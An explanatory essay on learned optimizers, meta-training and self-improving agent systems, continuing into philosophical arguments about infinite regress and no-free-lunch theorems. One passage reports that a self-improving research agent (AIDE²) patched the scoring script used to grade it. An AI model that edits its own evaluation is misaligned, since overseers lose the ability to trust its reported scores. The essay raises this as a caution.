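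Part of the apparent effect of design in the table comes from how meta-training was carried out. Celo's meta-training first trains the update rule, then freezes it and trains a separate network that schedules the step size. Training both parts together lowered Celo's score from 1.20 to 0.89, which is below three of the other four designs with augmentation.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Practical Tradeoffs Between Memory, Compute, and Performance in Learned Optimizers*. They meta-trained several designs on a single task, either a clothing classifier or a small image network, and tested them on others. Most generalized poorly, and the results seemed to depend more on the details of meta-training than on the design. In two runs with different random seeds, one design improved at first on both its training task and an unfamiliar one, and beat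 the hand-designed optimizers on both. It then kept improving on its training task but got worse on the other. Stopping earlier would have produced a more general optimizer from the same design and task.

Metz and colleagues saw something similar when they tuned NAdamW on the clothing classifier. As they searched through more settings, the best ones for that task eventually did worse on two of the four others. Hand-designed rules can therefore also become too specialized to the tasks people tune them on. Metz and colleagues caution that they relied mainly on two simple tasks and studied meta-generalization only to a limited extent.

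Stronger evidence comes from *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (July 2026), which presents ELO, a new meta-training method that can be used with existing designs. ELO makes two changes. The first is a buffer that stores the state of an inner run at its lowest loss. Four times out of five, the next run resumes from a stored state, so meta-training spends more time on the late stages, where learned optimizers tend to fail.

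The other change is imitation. At each step, ELO computes the update that an expert such as Adam or Muon would make and mixes it with the learned optimizer's own update:

θₙ₊₁ = (1 − α)·θ(expert) + α·θ(learned)
meta-loss = (1 − α)·(imitation loss) + α·(task loss).

Here θ(expert) and θ(learned) are the weights that each update would produce, and α rises from 0 to 1 over meta-training. The imitation loss measures how far the learned update differs from the expert's, weighting direction at 0.7 and size at 0.3. At the start, the learned optimizer is trained only to copy the expert, and by the end only to reduce the task loss. The buffer alone made meta-training unstable, imitation alone helped substantially, and the two together worked best.

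The researchers applied ELO to Celo2 and to the older small-network design from Metz, Freeman and colleagues, using the same four image tasks as Celo2. They then used each optimizer to train a large vision transformer on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs.

| Design | Accuracy after ordinary meta-training | Accuracy after ELO |
|---|---|---|
| Older small network | 32.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.9% | 76.4% |

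The choice of design changed accuracy by 43.8 percentage points after ordinary meta-training, but by only 1.3 after ELO. ELO raised accuracy by 43 points for the older design and by about half a point for Celo2. No single figure describes how much design contributes, because the contribution depends on the meta-training, as the comparison view implies. Celo2's added structure and ELO's meta-training seem to solve much the same problem.

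ELO gives designers another way to pass on what they know. Adam was the best expert for the older design and Muon for Celo2, so these rules come from hand-designed optimizers as well as image tasks. The researchers found that their optimizers still generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones, and Muon reached the lowest loss on a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They believe that broader generality depends crucially on large-scale meta-training, which they could not afford.

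### More environments for a reinforcement-learning rule

The clearest case of the same approach with more tasks is DiscoRL, the reinforcement learning rule mentioned earlier whose internal predictions reflect upcoming large rewards. To discover it, Oh et al. (2025) ran a large population of agents in many environments, such as video games. All the agents share one meta-network, which produces the loss function they use to update their policies and predictions. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first updates it produces are useless. Meta-training then improves it based on how well the agents perform.

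The first version, Disco57, was meta-trained on 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that its average over the middle half of Atari results was 13.86, higher than that of any earlier hand-designed rule. That score is weak evidence of generality because it comes from the same games. But Disco57 also performed well in environments it had not encountered, with very different observations and actions.

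For Disco103, Oh and colleagues added two harder collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They tested Disco57 and Disco103 on three games that neither had encountered, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rule's performance increased with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments. However, these three properties changed together, and they also list the total amount of experience as a factor. A fairer test of variety would give Disco57 as much experience as Disco103, but only on Atari.

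This supports the outermost-process view more directly than VeLO does, because the main change between the two versions was in their training. It does not show that design was unimportant. Both versions benefited, for example, from people's decision that agents should make predictions without a fixed meaning.

### One behavior and its suggested origin

Moudgil and colleagues also tried to trace a single behavior of a learned optimizer to its meta-training. They trained a vision transformer for 50,000 steps and tracked its weight norms, which measure the overall size of its weights. With Celo2, the norms changed much as they did with AdamW, but with VeLO they changed in an unusual way. The researchers attribute the norms under Celo2 to its normalized updates, which is a constitutive explanation, and those under VeLO to its meta-objective, the final loss, which is an origin explanation.

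The origin explanation is plausible because a final-loss objective depends only on the loss at the end of the run. Suppose the one-weight model, with a = 1, takes two steps that may differ in size. One rule moves the weight from 1 to 0 and leaves it there. Another moves it from 1 to 3 and then to 0. Both reach a final loss of 0, but the average loss over the two steps is 0 for the first rule and 2.25 for the second. Metz and colleagues warn that optimizers trained on final loss may let the loss level off or even rise partway through a run. VeLO's loss often drops sharply just before the end.

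But a final-loss objective permits such a detour without requiring it. It explains why meta-training did not prevent unusual norms more than why VeLO's norms took this particular course. There is also a rival explanation. When Metz and colleagues used VeLO to train a language model with 100 million weights, many runs diverged because values inside the model grew without limit. They thought this was probably because the model was much larger than VeLO's meta-training tasks, and a little weight decay fixed it. The unusual norms in the vision transformer could have a similar cause.

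Researchers could decide between these explanations by meta-training VeLO's design twice on the same tasks, once on final loss and once on average loss, and comparing the norms. The reduced VeLO in *Celo* already covers half of this test, since it was meta-trained on average loss. If a version trained on final loss behaved the same way, the meta-objective could not explain the unusual norms.

### The combination nobody has tried

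VeLO and Celo2 differ in their tasks, formulas, meta-objectives, amounts of computing and need for tuning. Researchers could separate the effect of the tasks from that of the design with a crossed experiment like the one described earlier, meta-training each design once on Celo2's four tasks and once on VeLO's wide range. Every run would have to use the same meta-objective, method of estimating slopes, augmentation and number of meta-updates. Using only the quicker tasks from VeLO's range would reduce the computing needed.

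The reduced VeLO on four tasks comes close to one of these combinations. The most informative combination, Celo2's design with VeLO's range of tasks, is missing. Muon could serve as a further control because it has nearly the same hand-written structure as Celo2 but no meta-training.

The test should use models larger than any in either set of tasks. If Celo2 did equally well with four tasks and with the wide range, and Muon matched it, Celo2's generality would come mainly from its designers. If the wide range improved both designs by about the same amount, the tasks would contribute separately from the design. If the wide range helped VeLO a great deal and Celo2 hardly at all, hand-built structure could replace varied experience, and the two optimizers would owe their generality to different sources. The results with ELO make this last outcome the most likely, since better meta-training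 greatly improved the weaker design and barely changed the stronger one.

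## Whether optimizers that train themselves remove the human-designed starting point

Whatever that experiment showed, people would have chosen both sets of tasks and written both formulas. Celo2's hand-built structure illustrates the broader claim that the chain of origins behind a network's behavior stops at human designers, who also decide which tasks meta-training uses and what it rewards. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes the similar point that, in meta-learning generally, designers specify the outer procedure and the learning rules it produces do not change it.

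Engineers also act as an optimizer outside meta-training, since they try out architectures, adjust settings, look at the results and keep what works. This matters most when an outcome is rare. A single training run might be very unlikely to produce a certain kind of network, but engineers who want one can keep changing the setup until they get it. Their search then explains the result better than the training rule does.

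People did much of the work of meta-training the 2020 optimizer, which used around 6,000 training tasks. Metz and colleagues meta-trained it with Adam, trying learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.003 and always running more than one random seed. When progress stalled, they looked through the results by hand and picked several candidates to train further. They also limited every component of the meta-gradient to between −0.1 and 0.1, and were surprised to find that no training took place without this limit.

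Researchers have tried to remove the human-designed starting point by having learned optimizers train one another, letting systems rewrite their own learning procedures, and stacking optimizers on top of each other.

### A learned optimizer in Adam's place

Metz and colleagues used their finished optimizer instead of Adam to meta-train new optimizers from random starting weights. Over 10,000 meta-updates, it did about as well as Adam with a hand-tuned learning rate, although none of its own training tasks had resembled training an optimizer. They compared the result to a self-hosting compiler, which can translate its own source code into machine instructions.

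The comparison also supports the claim about human designers. The first version of such a compiler needs another program to translate it, just as the first learned optimizer needed Adam to train it. Later optimizers have a longer history than the first, but that history still includes Adam, which people designed.

The learned optimizer still needed some of the hand-built arrangements, and it made no progress without the limit of 0.1 that people had set for Adam. The new optimizers got worse after 10,000 meta-updates. Metz and colleagues took this as a sign that meta-training should include inner runs longer than the 10,000-step maximum they had used.

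### Ten random optimizers

A year later, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) left out Adam in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*. They started with ten learned optimizers with random weights and trained each one using another member of the group. The tasks were again varied, including language modeling and image classification.

About every three hours, the system compared two randomly chosen optimizers on 100 tasks and kept the better one's weights and trainer. It then had a 50% chance of switching to a different trainer from the group and a 10% chance of drawing a new unroll length of 200, 300, 400 or 800 steps. This procedure, called population-based training, ran for ten days on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores, using up to 120 million core-hours.

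At first the optimizers learned slowly or diverged, because every trainer was random. After some days they matched Adam with one learning rate for all tasks. Progress sped up because better optimizers were also better trainers. By the end, the optimizers beat Adam even when its learning rate was tuned separately for each task. That comparison used tasks from the training distribution, so it does not show how the optimizers would perform outside that distribution.

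The one-weight model can reproduce this acceleration. Earlier, each meta-update subtracted 0.05 times the slope of the average loss, 14η − 5, from the step size η. Suppose η also helps to set the size of its own updates:

η ← η − 0.1η(14η − 5).

When η starts at 0.001, each increase makes the next one larger for most of the run. η is only 0.0075 after five updates, but it reaches 0.052 after ten, 0.228 after fifteen and 0.348 after twenty. It then settles at the same value as before, 5/14, or about 0.357.

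If η starts at −0.001, training goes wrong in the same accelerating way. A negative step size moves weights uphill, so the rule's updates to itself make η more negative, and after fifteen updates it is about −1.27. Self-training alone cannot correct this, but a procedure that compares several rules by their results and discards the worse ones can. This suggests why Metz and colleagues needed selection as well as self-training.

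The factor of 0.1 matters too. If it were 1, an η that started at 0.001 would reach 0.64 after four updates, −1.87 after five and about −60 after six. A person still has to limit the feedback, much as Metz and colleagues had to limit the meta-gradient in 2020.

In the 2021 experiment, optimizer A might train B while B trains A, so a diagram of the system would contain a loop. But whenever A updates B, A already has weights, which came from earlier updates. Spread out in time, the loop becomes a chain that starts with ten sets of random numbers. Nobody designed those particular numbers, but people did design a good deal of what turned them into working optimizers:

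- the formula that contains the weights, based on the 2020 design, which takes in running averages of past gradients and scales its steps down so that training does not become chaotic
- the tasks and the score
- the method of computing meta-gradients from truncated runs, and the four unroll lengths
- the rule for comparing, copying and reassigning optimizers

The experiment therefore shows that a good learned optimizer does not need a hand-designed optimizer such as Adam anywhere in its history. This refutes a narrow version of the human-designer claim, but not the broader version.

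### Networks that rewrite themselves

The idea of a learning method that applies to itself is much older than these experiments. Schmidhuber (1987), in *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, proposed applying a system's initial learning strategies to themselves so that better ones could evolve, without stopping at the first meta-level. The system still had to start from an initial representation that it could inspect and change, and it needed evolutionary pressure to make the changes useful. The thesis's own experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference, and the computers of the time were far too weak to make one likely.

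Later versions also have explicit starting points. *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) describes the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code and the utility function that defines "useful". The machine could replace all of its original code, but only after that code had proved the changes useful by the original standard.

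Kirsch and Schmidhuber propose a more practical method, which they call fitness monotonic execution. It keeps a collection of networks, each able to change all of its own weights, and repeats three steps:

1. Choose a network from the collection, with a higher chance for those that have earned more reward per unit of time.
2. Run it for 1,000 steps, during which it acts, receives rewards and changes its own weights.
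3. Add the changed network to the collection.

Nothing outside the network specifies how its weights should change. If W is a layer's grid of weights, multiplying it by the input gives the layer's output and also a key k, a query q and a learning rate β. Leaving out the functions that keep the numbers within bounds, the layer then computes

W ← W + β(Wq − Wk)kᵀ.

The update moves W's output for k toward its output for q. It resembles the memory update in linear attention, except that W also produces k, q and β, so a change to W affects how W changes later. Any weights the update could not change would keep their random starting values, because the method has no other way to set them.

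The first test was a choice between two levers, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0. Starting from a random network, the method took about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection to find a network that always chose the better lever. Hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, did equally well, so this test shows no benefit from self-modification.

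The second test was cart-pole, a standard problem in which a cart has to move to keep a pole upright. The self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing with tuned noise and eventually balanced the pole for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that selection favored networks that were good at modifying themselves as well as good at the task. This is plausible, but the update formula might also produce more useful random changes than independent noise does, even in a network that has not learned to improve itself. Comparing how early and late networks modify themselves on a new task would help separate the two explanations.

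In a third test, the good and bad levers swapped at random times. Only the networks that received their rewards as input learned to switch levers.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave it open whether their method is a minimal meta-optimizer. An optimizer usually specifies how to change a solution, whereas here the networks generate the changes. The method may still count as one because it favors whatever earns more reward, just as natural selection favors fitness without specifying mutations. The label makes little difference to where the chain of origins ends, because people still chose the rewards, the selection rule and the architecture. But with this method, people provide a standard of success and a form that solutions must take, and no longer a procedure for improving them.

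### Programs that edit their own improvement procedure

Recent systems apply the same idea to programs built around language models. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start from the problem that a fixed program's design limits the improvements it can make to another program. Adding a third program to improve the fixed one only moves the problem up a level, and they write that this "ultimately leads to an infinite regress of meta-levels."

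One design combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program's code, including its own, in a single program. The system saves each new version in an archive and picks versions from it to modify further.

The self-modifying system ran five times for 100 rounds on two problems, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. The median test score rose from 0 to 0.71 for papers and from 0.06 to 0.37 for the robot. The starting score of 0 for papers was due to answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the format. When the original meta agent was kept throughout, the scores reached only 0 and 0.21. An earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, scored 0.59 and 0.35 after being adapted to each problem by hand, and its differences from the self-modifying system could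 be due to chance. The self-modifying system thus produced for itself roughly what engineers would otherwise have written for each problem.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the gain came from the task agent or the meta agent. They moved one, both or neither to a new problem, which was to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics. The meta agent then produced new task agents for 50 rounds without changing itself. The table gives the median improvement in test score.

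| | Original meta agent | Meta agent from earlier runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original task agent | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Task agent from earlier runs | 0.10 | 0.63 |

In this small crossed experiment, the meta agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit. The 0.10 is uncertain, as its confidence interval extends to 0.56. The earlier runs had added ways of tracking results and remembering insights between rounds, which are useful on almost any problem.

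The advantage was much smaller in a longer, 200-round test in which the meta agent could also change. Programs from the earlier runs reached 0.64 and the original program 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. The system may depend less on its starting meta agent when it has enough rounds to revise itself, but the two tests differed in more than length.

Other parts stayed fixed in the main experiments, including the language model, the tasks, the evaluation and the rule for choosing which version to modify next. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) notes that the system can revise its own improvement procedure but leaves the evaluator unchanged. The language model is a particularly large fixed part because it could already write code at the start, whereas the 2021 optimizers started from random weights.

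Zhang and colleagues present preliminary work on letting the system change its selection rule, but they also say that fixed components make experiments safer and more stable. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a theoretical framework in which goals can drift unless the standard of evaluation is based on something outside the system. People may therefore have good reason to keep control of the evaluation, even if a system could take it over.

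In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an improved program takes over the outermost role. In their system, AIDE², one agent solves machine-learning and programming problems on a fixed budget, and another rewrites the first one's code. A rewrite replaces the current version only if it scores higher on data that the agent being graded can't see. In eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

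That human-built agent also did all the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues then replaced it with an agent that the system had produced partway through the run, and compared the two as rewriters over three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grade was 0.780 with the machine-improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. Three runs are too few to show that either is better. They do show that the human-built agent could be replaced, although the replacement came from its own rewriting.

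The system could also affect its own evaluation to some extent. In one task, a single failed test case made the scoring script crash on all the others, and the final agent contained a patch that prevented this. The patch repaired the scoring, but it shows that the line between what a system may edit and what people meant to keep fixed can be easy to cross.

### How much the top setting matters

If no system has removed every human choice, the question becomes how much each choice matters. The outermost step size is a good place to start, because somebody has to set it in any meta-training that uses gradients. In the one-weight model, let κ be that step size:

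η ← η − κ(14η − 5).

Subtracting 5/14 from both sides shows what happens to the error, the distance between η and its best value:

new error = (1 − 14κ) × old error.

The error shrinks as long as κ is between 0 and 1/7. The table shows three choices of κ, starting from η = 0.

| κ | Error multiplies by | η after 10 updates | η after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.278 | 0.357 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
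| 0.2 | −1.8 | −127 | about −10²⁵ |

After ten updates, the choice between 0.01 and 0.05 still affects the trained model. For an inner task with a = 1, the final weight is 0.722 with 0.01 and 0.643 with 0.05. After 100 updates, the difference is less than one part in a million, and nobody could tell from the finished rule which value the person had chosen. With κ = 0.2, η overshoots further with each update and never settles.

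By the interventionist test, κ therefore explains why meta-training succeeded rather than failed, but after 100 updates it does not explain why η is 0.357 rather than some other number. The tasks explain that value, and their effect, unlike that of κ, does not disappear with more updates. If only one task in ten were steep, η would approach 0.5 with any of these three values of κ, including 0.2, because fewer steep tasks make the average loss less steeply curved.

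Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, try to make the top setting matter less by adding levels. They let gradient descent adjust its own step size α during training:

αᵢ₊₁ = αᵢ + κ ∇f(wᵢ)·∇f(wᵢ₋₁).

The last term multiplies the two most recent gradients. α grows if they point the same way, because the steps have been too small, and shrinks if they point in opposite directions, because the last step went too far. Another level can adjust κ in the same way, and more levels can be added above that. All of these updates happen within a single inner run, so no level needs a complete run of the level below before it can update, as it does in the meta-training of a learned optimizer.

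They tested these towers on a network with 128 hidden units that learned to recognize handwritten digits in one pass through the data. Gradient descent with a fixed step size of 0.01 reached 77.5% accuracy. Adding a level that adjusted the step size, again starting from 0.01, raised accuracy to 88.4%. That run learned a step size of 0.145. A new run that used 0.145 from the start reached 88.8%, slightly higher because finding that value had taken up part of the first run.

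Chandra and colleagues then built taller towers in which every level started with the same step size, and varied that step size widely. With each added level, the starting step size could be about ten times smaller without ruining the result, until the benefit leveled off after five or six levels. Computing time grew only in proportion to the height of the tower. They tested towers of up to 50 levels, but write that three or four are enough to be highly effective.

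The improvement applied only to starting values that were too small. With starting values above 100, towers of every height did badly. Chandra and colleagues suggest that small steps change the weights only slightly, so the gradients still indicate that the steps should be larger. Steps that are far too large change the weights so much that the gradients become mostly noise.

The same asymmetry appears in the one-weight model, even without noise. An extra level can adjust κ by adding 0.001 times the product of the last two slopes of the average loss. With a starting κ of 0.001, η then reaches 0.345 after five updates, compared with 0.024 without the extra level. A starting κ of 0.2, which failed before, now brings η within 0.001 of its best value after five updates. But if κ starts at 1, η goes to 5, then −39, then about −19,000. The extra level calculates its correction from slopes that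 are already enormous, so the correction overshoots as well.

A tower of optimizers therefore widens the range of top-level settings that lead to the same result, but it must still start within that range. Adding levels also doesn't change the formula that every level repeats, which people wrote, or the loss at the bottom, which every level uses to adjust the one below.

Human choices disappear easily in the one-weight model because its average loss has only one minimum. But in real meta-training, Metz and colleagues found that the best learning rate for Adam was very sensitive and depended on how long meta-training lasted, and that results varied with the random seed. Even optimizers with the same score on the meta-training tasks responded differently to further training, for reasons the researchers could not identify. At that scale, a human-chosen setting for the outermost rule can still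 affect the finished optimizer, even when the effect does not appear in its score.

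## Whether a chain of origins must end for an explanation to succeed

The people who choose the settings for meta-training have origins too. In the one-weight model, someone decides that half the tasks will be steep. That person learned about probability from a teacher, who learned from other teachers, and evolution shaped all their brains. Nobody can trace this chain to its end. If an explanation must include the whole chain to succeed, then nobody has explained why the weight ended at 0.643.

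The chain is probably not infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* points out that we have good evidence that time began with the Big Bang, and some reason to think that every change takes at least some minimum time. If both are true, there cannot have been an endless series of earlier events. But an unfinished chain raises much the same worry as an infinite one, because the last cause anyone cites still lacks an explanation.

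### Borrowed sugar and copied step sizes

The encyclopedia illustrates the worry with borrowed sugar. Anne needs a bag of sugar and borrows one from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on. If the chain ends, Anne's sugar came from the last lender, who is now a bag short. If it never ends, Anne has gained a bag and nobody has lost one. We can then explain how each person got the bag, but not why there is a bag in the chain at all.

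Every natural number has a successor, and few people count this endless series against arithmetic. Nolan, in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, argues that regresses can be vicious for several different reasons, and that some are vicious only because they are extravagant. The idea that the Earth rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on forever, involves no contradiction, but it adds infinitely many turtles for which we have no evidence. That objection does not apply to the chain behind a trained network, since we already know that its designers had teachers and ancestors.

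The sugar regress has a different fault, which a distinction from the philosopher Bob Hale helps to identify. Hale calls an explanation transmissive if it explains why one thing has a property partly by the fact that another thing has it. Breanna can lend Anne sugar only because she has some herself, so the explanation of Anne's sugar is transmissive and relies on the very property it was meant to explain. In a non-transmissive explanation, the second thing may also have the property, but that is not why the first thing has it.

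By contrast, the inner run's explanation of the weight of 0.643 depends on the value of the step size, not on where that value came from, as the screening-off argument showed.

Ricki Bliss and Graham Priest argue that an endless regress can explain each of its members while leaving something else unexplained. Priest imagines an infinite row of objects, each of which becomes active only if the one before it is active, so either all are active or none are. If all are, each is active because the one before it is, but nothing in the row explains why all are active rather than none. Bliss concludes that whether such a regress is vicious depends on what we wanted it to explain.

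A chain of optimizers could resemble Priest's row if each optimizer copied its step size from its predecessor. Each value of 5/14 would then have an explanation, but a chain in which every step size was 1 would be explained equally well. If each optimizer instead corrects the value it receives, using the meta-update with κ = 0.05, each correction leaves 0.3 of the previous error. After ten corrections, chains that started at 0 and 1 differ by about six millionths.

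The contrast holds even for chains without a beginning. If the error has always stayed below some limit B, then looking back n steps shows that

present error ≤ 0.3ⁿ × B.

This is true for every n, so the present error must be zero. An endless chain of corrections therefore determines the step size, unlike an endless chain of copies. The tasks make the corrected step size close to 5/14, and would do so even if the earlier step sizes had been far from it.

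### Explaining every member of a series

Some philosophers hold that once we have explained each member of a series, nothing about the series is left to explain. They are responding to arguments such as Leibniz's, that the series of created things must have a sufficient reason outside the series, and that this reason is God (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Cosmological Argument*).

In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the character Demea asks why this succession of causes has existed from eternity, rather than another succession or none. Another character, Cleanthes, replies that anyone who had been told the cause of each of twenty particles of matter would be unreasonable to ask for the cause of all twenty, because that "is sufficiently explained in explaining the cause of the parts." In 1959 Paul Edwards argued in the same way that if we know why each of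 five Inuit people is in New York, we know why the group is there. In a passage that the blogger exapologist (2012) quotes, Edwards called it absurd to ask for the cause of a whole series once each member has been explained.

The Hume–Edwards principle, as philosophers now call it, is that if you have explained every item in a collection, you have explained the collection. *Against the Cosmological Argument* argues that the principle misrepresents Hume's text, but most of the debate is about whether the principle is true.

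Burke (1984), in *Hume and Edwards on 'Why Is There Something Rather Than Nothing?'*, accepts that explaining each member of a collection explains the whole when the collection is twenty particles, but not when it is an infinite series of past states. Suppose matter has always existed. We can explain its existence at any moment by its earlier existence and a law of nature that conserves it. This explains why matter has existed always rather than only some of the time, but not why there has been any matter at all, since the conservation law is equally consistent with matter never existing.

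In another of Burke's counterexamples, a full-grown duck appears on a table. There is a last moment without the duck but no first moment with it, which is possible if time is continuous. The duck's existence at any moment can then be explained by its existence slightly earlier, together with the fact that healthy ducks normally last for more than an instant. Yet nobody would think this explained why there was a duck on the table.

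Pruss (2022), in *A cosmological argument from the Hume-Edwards Principle*, gives the example of a cannonball fired at noon. Each state of the ball after noon is explained by an earlier state that is also after noon. The Hume-Edwards Principle would then imply that the flight needs no further explanation, even though it depends on the firing of the cannon.

A defender of the Hume–Edwards principle can object that the cannonball example leaves out noon, the moment of firing. Explaining that moment requires mentioning the cannon. This reply suits training runs, which proceed in separate steps and so have a first one. Explaining every step of a run requires explaining its starting weights and training rule. The principle therefore holds for a finite run, but a full explanation still has to include causes outside the run.

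Pruss also uses the principle to argue against its usual defenders. If it is necessarily true, and infinite regresses and causal circles would be counterexamples to it, then both are impossible and there must be a first cause. But a critic can just as well accept infinite regresses and reject the principle for infinite collections. Pruss wrote in an earlier book that the principle was not very compelling for such collections, but now thinks he may have underestimated it.

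Even when each member of a chain has its own explanation, a shared one may be better. Ross Cameron argued in 2008 that a single explanation of many facts is preferable to a separate one for each, but Francesco Orilia disputes that stopping a regress provides such an explanation. The one-weight model does have a shared explanation. Showing that the average loss has its only minimum at 5/14 and that the updates shrink the error is more informative than listing every update in a hundred successful runs.

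### Plato's *Meno* and inherited fit

One level of learning may be enough to explain why a network gave one answer rather than a specified alternative, even if the origins of that level are unknown. But someone may also want to know why any learner suits its tasks in the first place. Citing an earlier learner that already suited those tasks doesn't answer this second question. If we say that Adam trained a good learned optimizer because Adam was already good at such problems, we still have to explain why Adam was good at them.

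In an early example, Plato's *Meno*, Socrates questions an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry, and the boy works out how to draw a square with twice the area of another. Socrates suggests that the boy is remembering what his soul knew before he was born. If so, memory would explain why he reached the right answer rather than a wrong one, but not how anyone came to know geometry. If the soul learned geometry in an earlier life, then it is possible to learn geometry without remembering it, and the boy could have done so in this life. If the soul was already remembering in that earlier life, we have to ask how it knew geometry in a still earlier one.

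Socrates also considers that the soul may always have had this knowledge. Another of Pruss's examples shows why that wouldn't explain the knowledge. A lamp comes on only after its button has been pressed infinitely many times, and then stays on. Alice has pressed the button once a day throughout an infinite past, so the lamp has always been on. It is on today because it was on yesterday, but Pruss denies that "It's always been like that" explains why it has always been on.

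Grimmer quotes Noam Chomsky's modern version of Plato's answer, in which a genetic endowment replaces the memory of an earlier existence. This is an improvement only if the genes came to fit the world without a source that already had the knowledge. Grimmer notes that early defenders of innate knowledge often attributed it to God, and later ones to evolution. A God who designed the mind would already have had that knowledge, whereas natural selection needs none.

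Selection needs contact with the tasks. Grimmer estimates that evolution has had access to about 730 billion words of language, assuming 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years, compared with the roughly 300 billion tokens used to train the language model GPT-3. This comparison overstates how much evolution could learn from those words, because they can affect genes only by affecting who survives and has children, whereas a language model gets a correction from every token. But exposure to language is still the right sort of cause, since using language over many generations could have adapted our ancestors' genes to it, even if no earlier creature had a brain suited to it.

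### Variation without foresight

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1974 that all such fit begins with blind variation and selective retention. According to the Principia Cybernetica Web, the process at the lowest level produces trials with no foresight about which will work. The bad ones disappear, and the good ones that remain can help to select later trials before the environment does. For example, an animal that can see a cliff can reject a step over the edge without taking it. Campbell called such a stand-in for the environment a vicarious selector. These selectors also vary and undergo selection, so the system forms a nested hierarchy. In meta-learning, the meta-objective is a similar stand-in for performance in later use.

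Bickhard and Campbell (2003) argue in *Variations in Variation and Selection* that only selection can ultimately explain fit. Without selection, a process could meet a requirement only by luck or by guidance toward it, and that guidance must itself come from luck or earlier selection. Luck might explain a single success, but it rarely explains a regular pattern of success.

They find the same process in the growth of a crystal. Molecules in a solution move at random, and those that reach the right position on the crystal's surface lose energy and stay there. If the solution is too hot, nothing stays in place. At absolute zero, nothing moves, so there are no new arrangements to retain. An orderly crystal grows only between these extremes, and nothing has to direct each molecule to its place.

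A small calculation shows how much retention can contribute. Suppose a lock has twenty two-position switches. Setting all of them at random opens the lock about once in a million tries. Keeping the correct switches in place and re-randomizing only the wrong ones opens it in about six rounds on average. Neither procedure has foresight, so the difference is entirely due to retention.

It is still unclear how widely the idea applies. *Without Miracles* raises the concern that the theory becomes a tautology if it says that all new knowledge must, "of necessity," begin with blind trials. But Campbell also made the bolder claim that blind variation and selective retention are fundamental to every real increase in knowledge, and that claim could turn out to be false.

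Gradient-based meta-training is a difficult case for this claim. The gradient gives a direction in which to change φ, so the change is not a blind trial. A defender can reply that people discovered this method by trial and error, but that may explain only why engineers use gradients, not why gradients work. If a loss is smooth and not already flat, a small enough step against its gradient will lower it. This is a mathematical fact, due neither to luck nor to selection, and Bickhard and Campbell's argument leaves out this kind of fit.

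Selection also depends on what the environment rewards. The lock was easy to open because each correct switch stayed in place. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, the learner has no partial success to retain, and the search again takes about a million tries. What a learner retains must also remain useful on later tasks. Without assumptions about which tasks are likely, this can't be expected: the no-free-lunch theorems show that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems.

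### No free lunch

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the original no-free-lunch theorems for learning in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a person who eats oatmeal on three mornings and tries to predict each time whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty, and 128 methods of predicting each day from the days before. Each method makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three, two in three, and three in one. If all sequences are equally likely, every method is right half the time on average.

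The theorem for classification is similar. Let A be any learning algorithm, and let f be the true assignment of one of two labels to each of a finite number of inputs. If every f is equally likely,

E_f [ share of A's mistakes on inputs outside the training set ] = 1/2.

This is because each f that gives an unseen input one label has a counterpart that agrees with it on all the training data but gives that input the other label. A receives the same data in both cases, so it makes the same guess, which is right for one f and wrong for the other.

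The result counts mistakes only on new inputs, and it may fail for other measures of error. It also assumes that the algorithm bases its conclusions on the data alone. Its most important assumption is that every possible f has the same weight in the average, although certain other symmetrical weightings also work.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under this weighting, however many tasty bowls a person has eaten, the next is as likely to be bad as good. Schurz (2023), in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, likewise calls the weighting hostile to induction. Wolpert replied to such complaints that anyone who trusts a particular algorithm has to show that the real weighting favors it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert never justified equal weighting either.

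A weaker theorem holds without weighting. For every learner that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly while another learner does well. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalized a version of this result so that a computer can check the proof. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021) points out that the original theorems do not apply to co-evolutionary optimization, in which candidates compete against one another. This exception doesn't obviously extend to optimizers that train one another, because their scores come from tasks they don't select.

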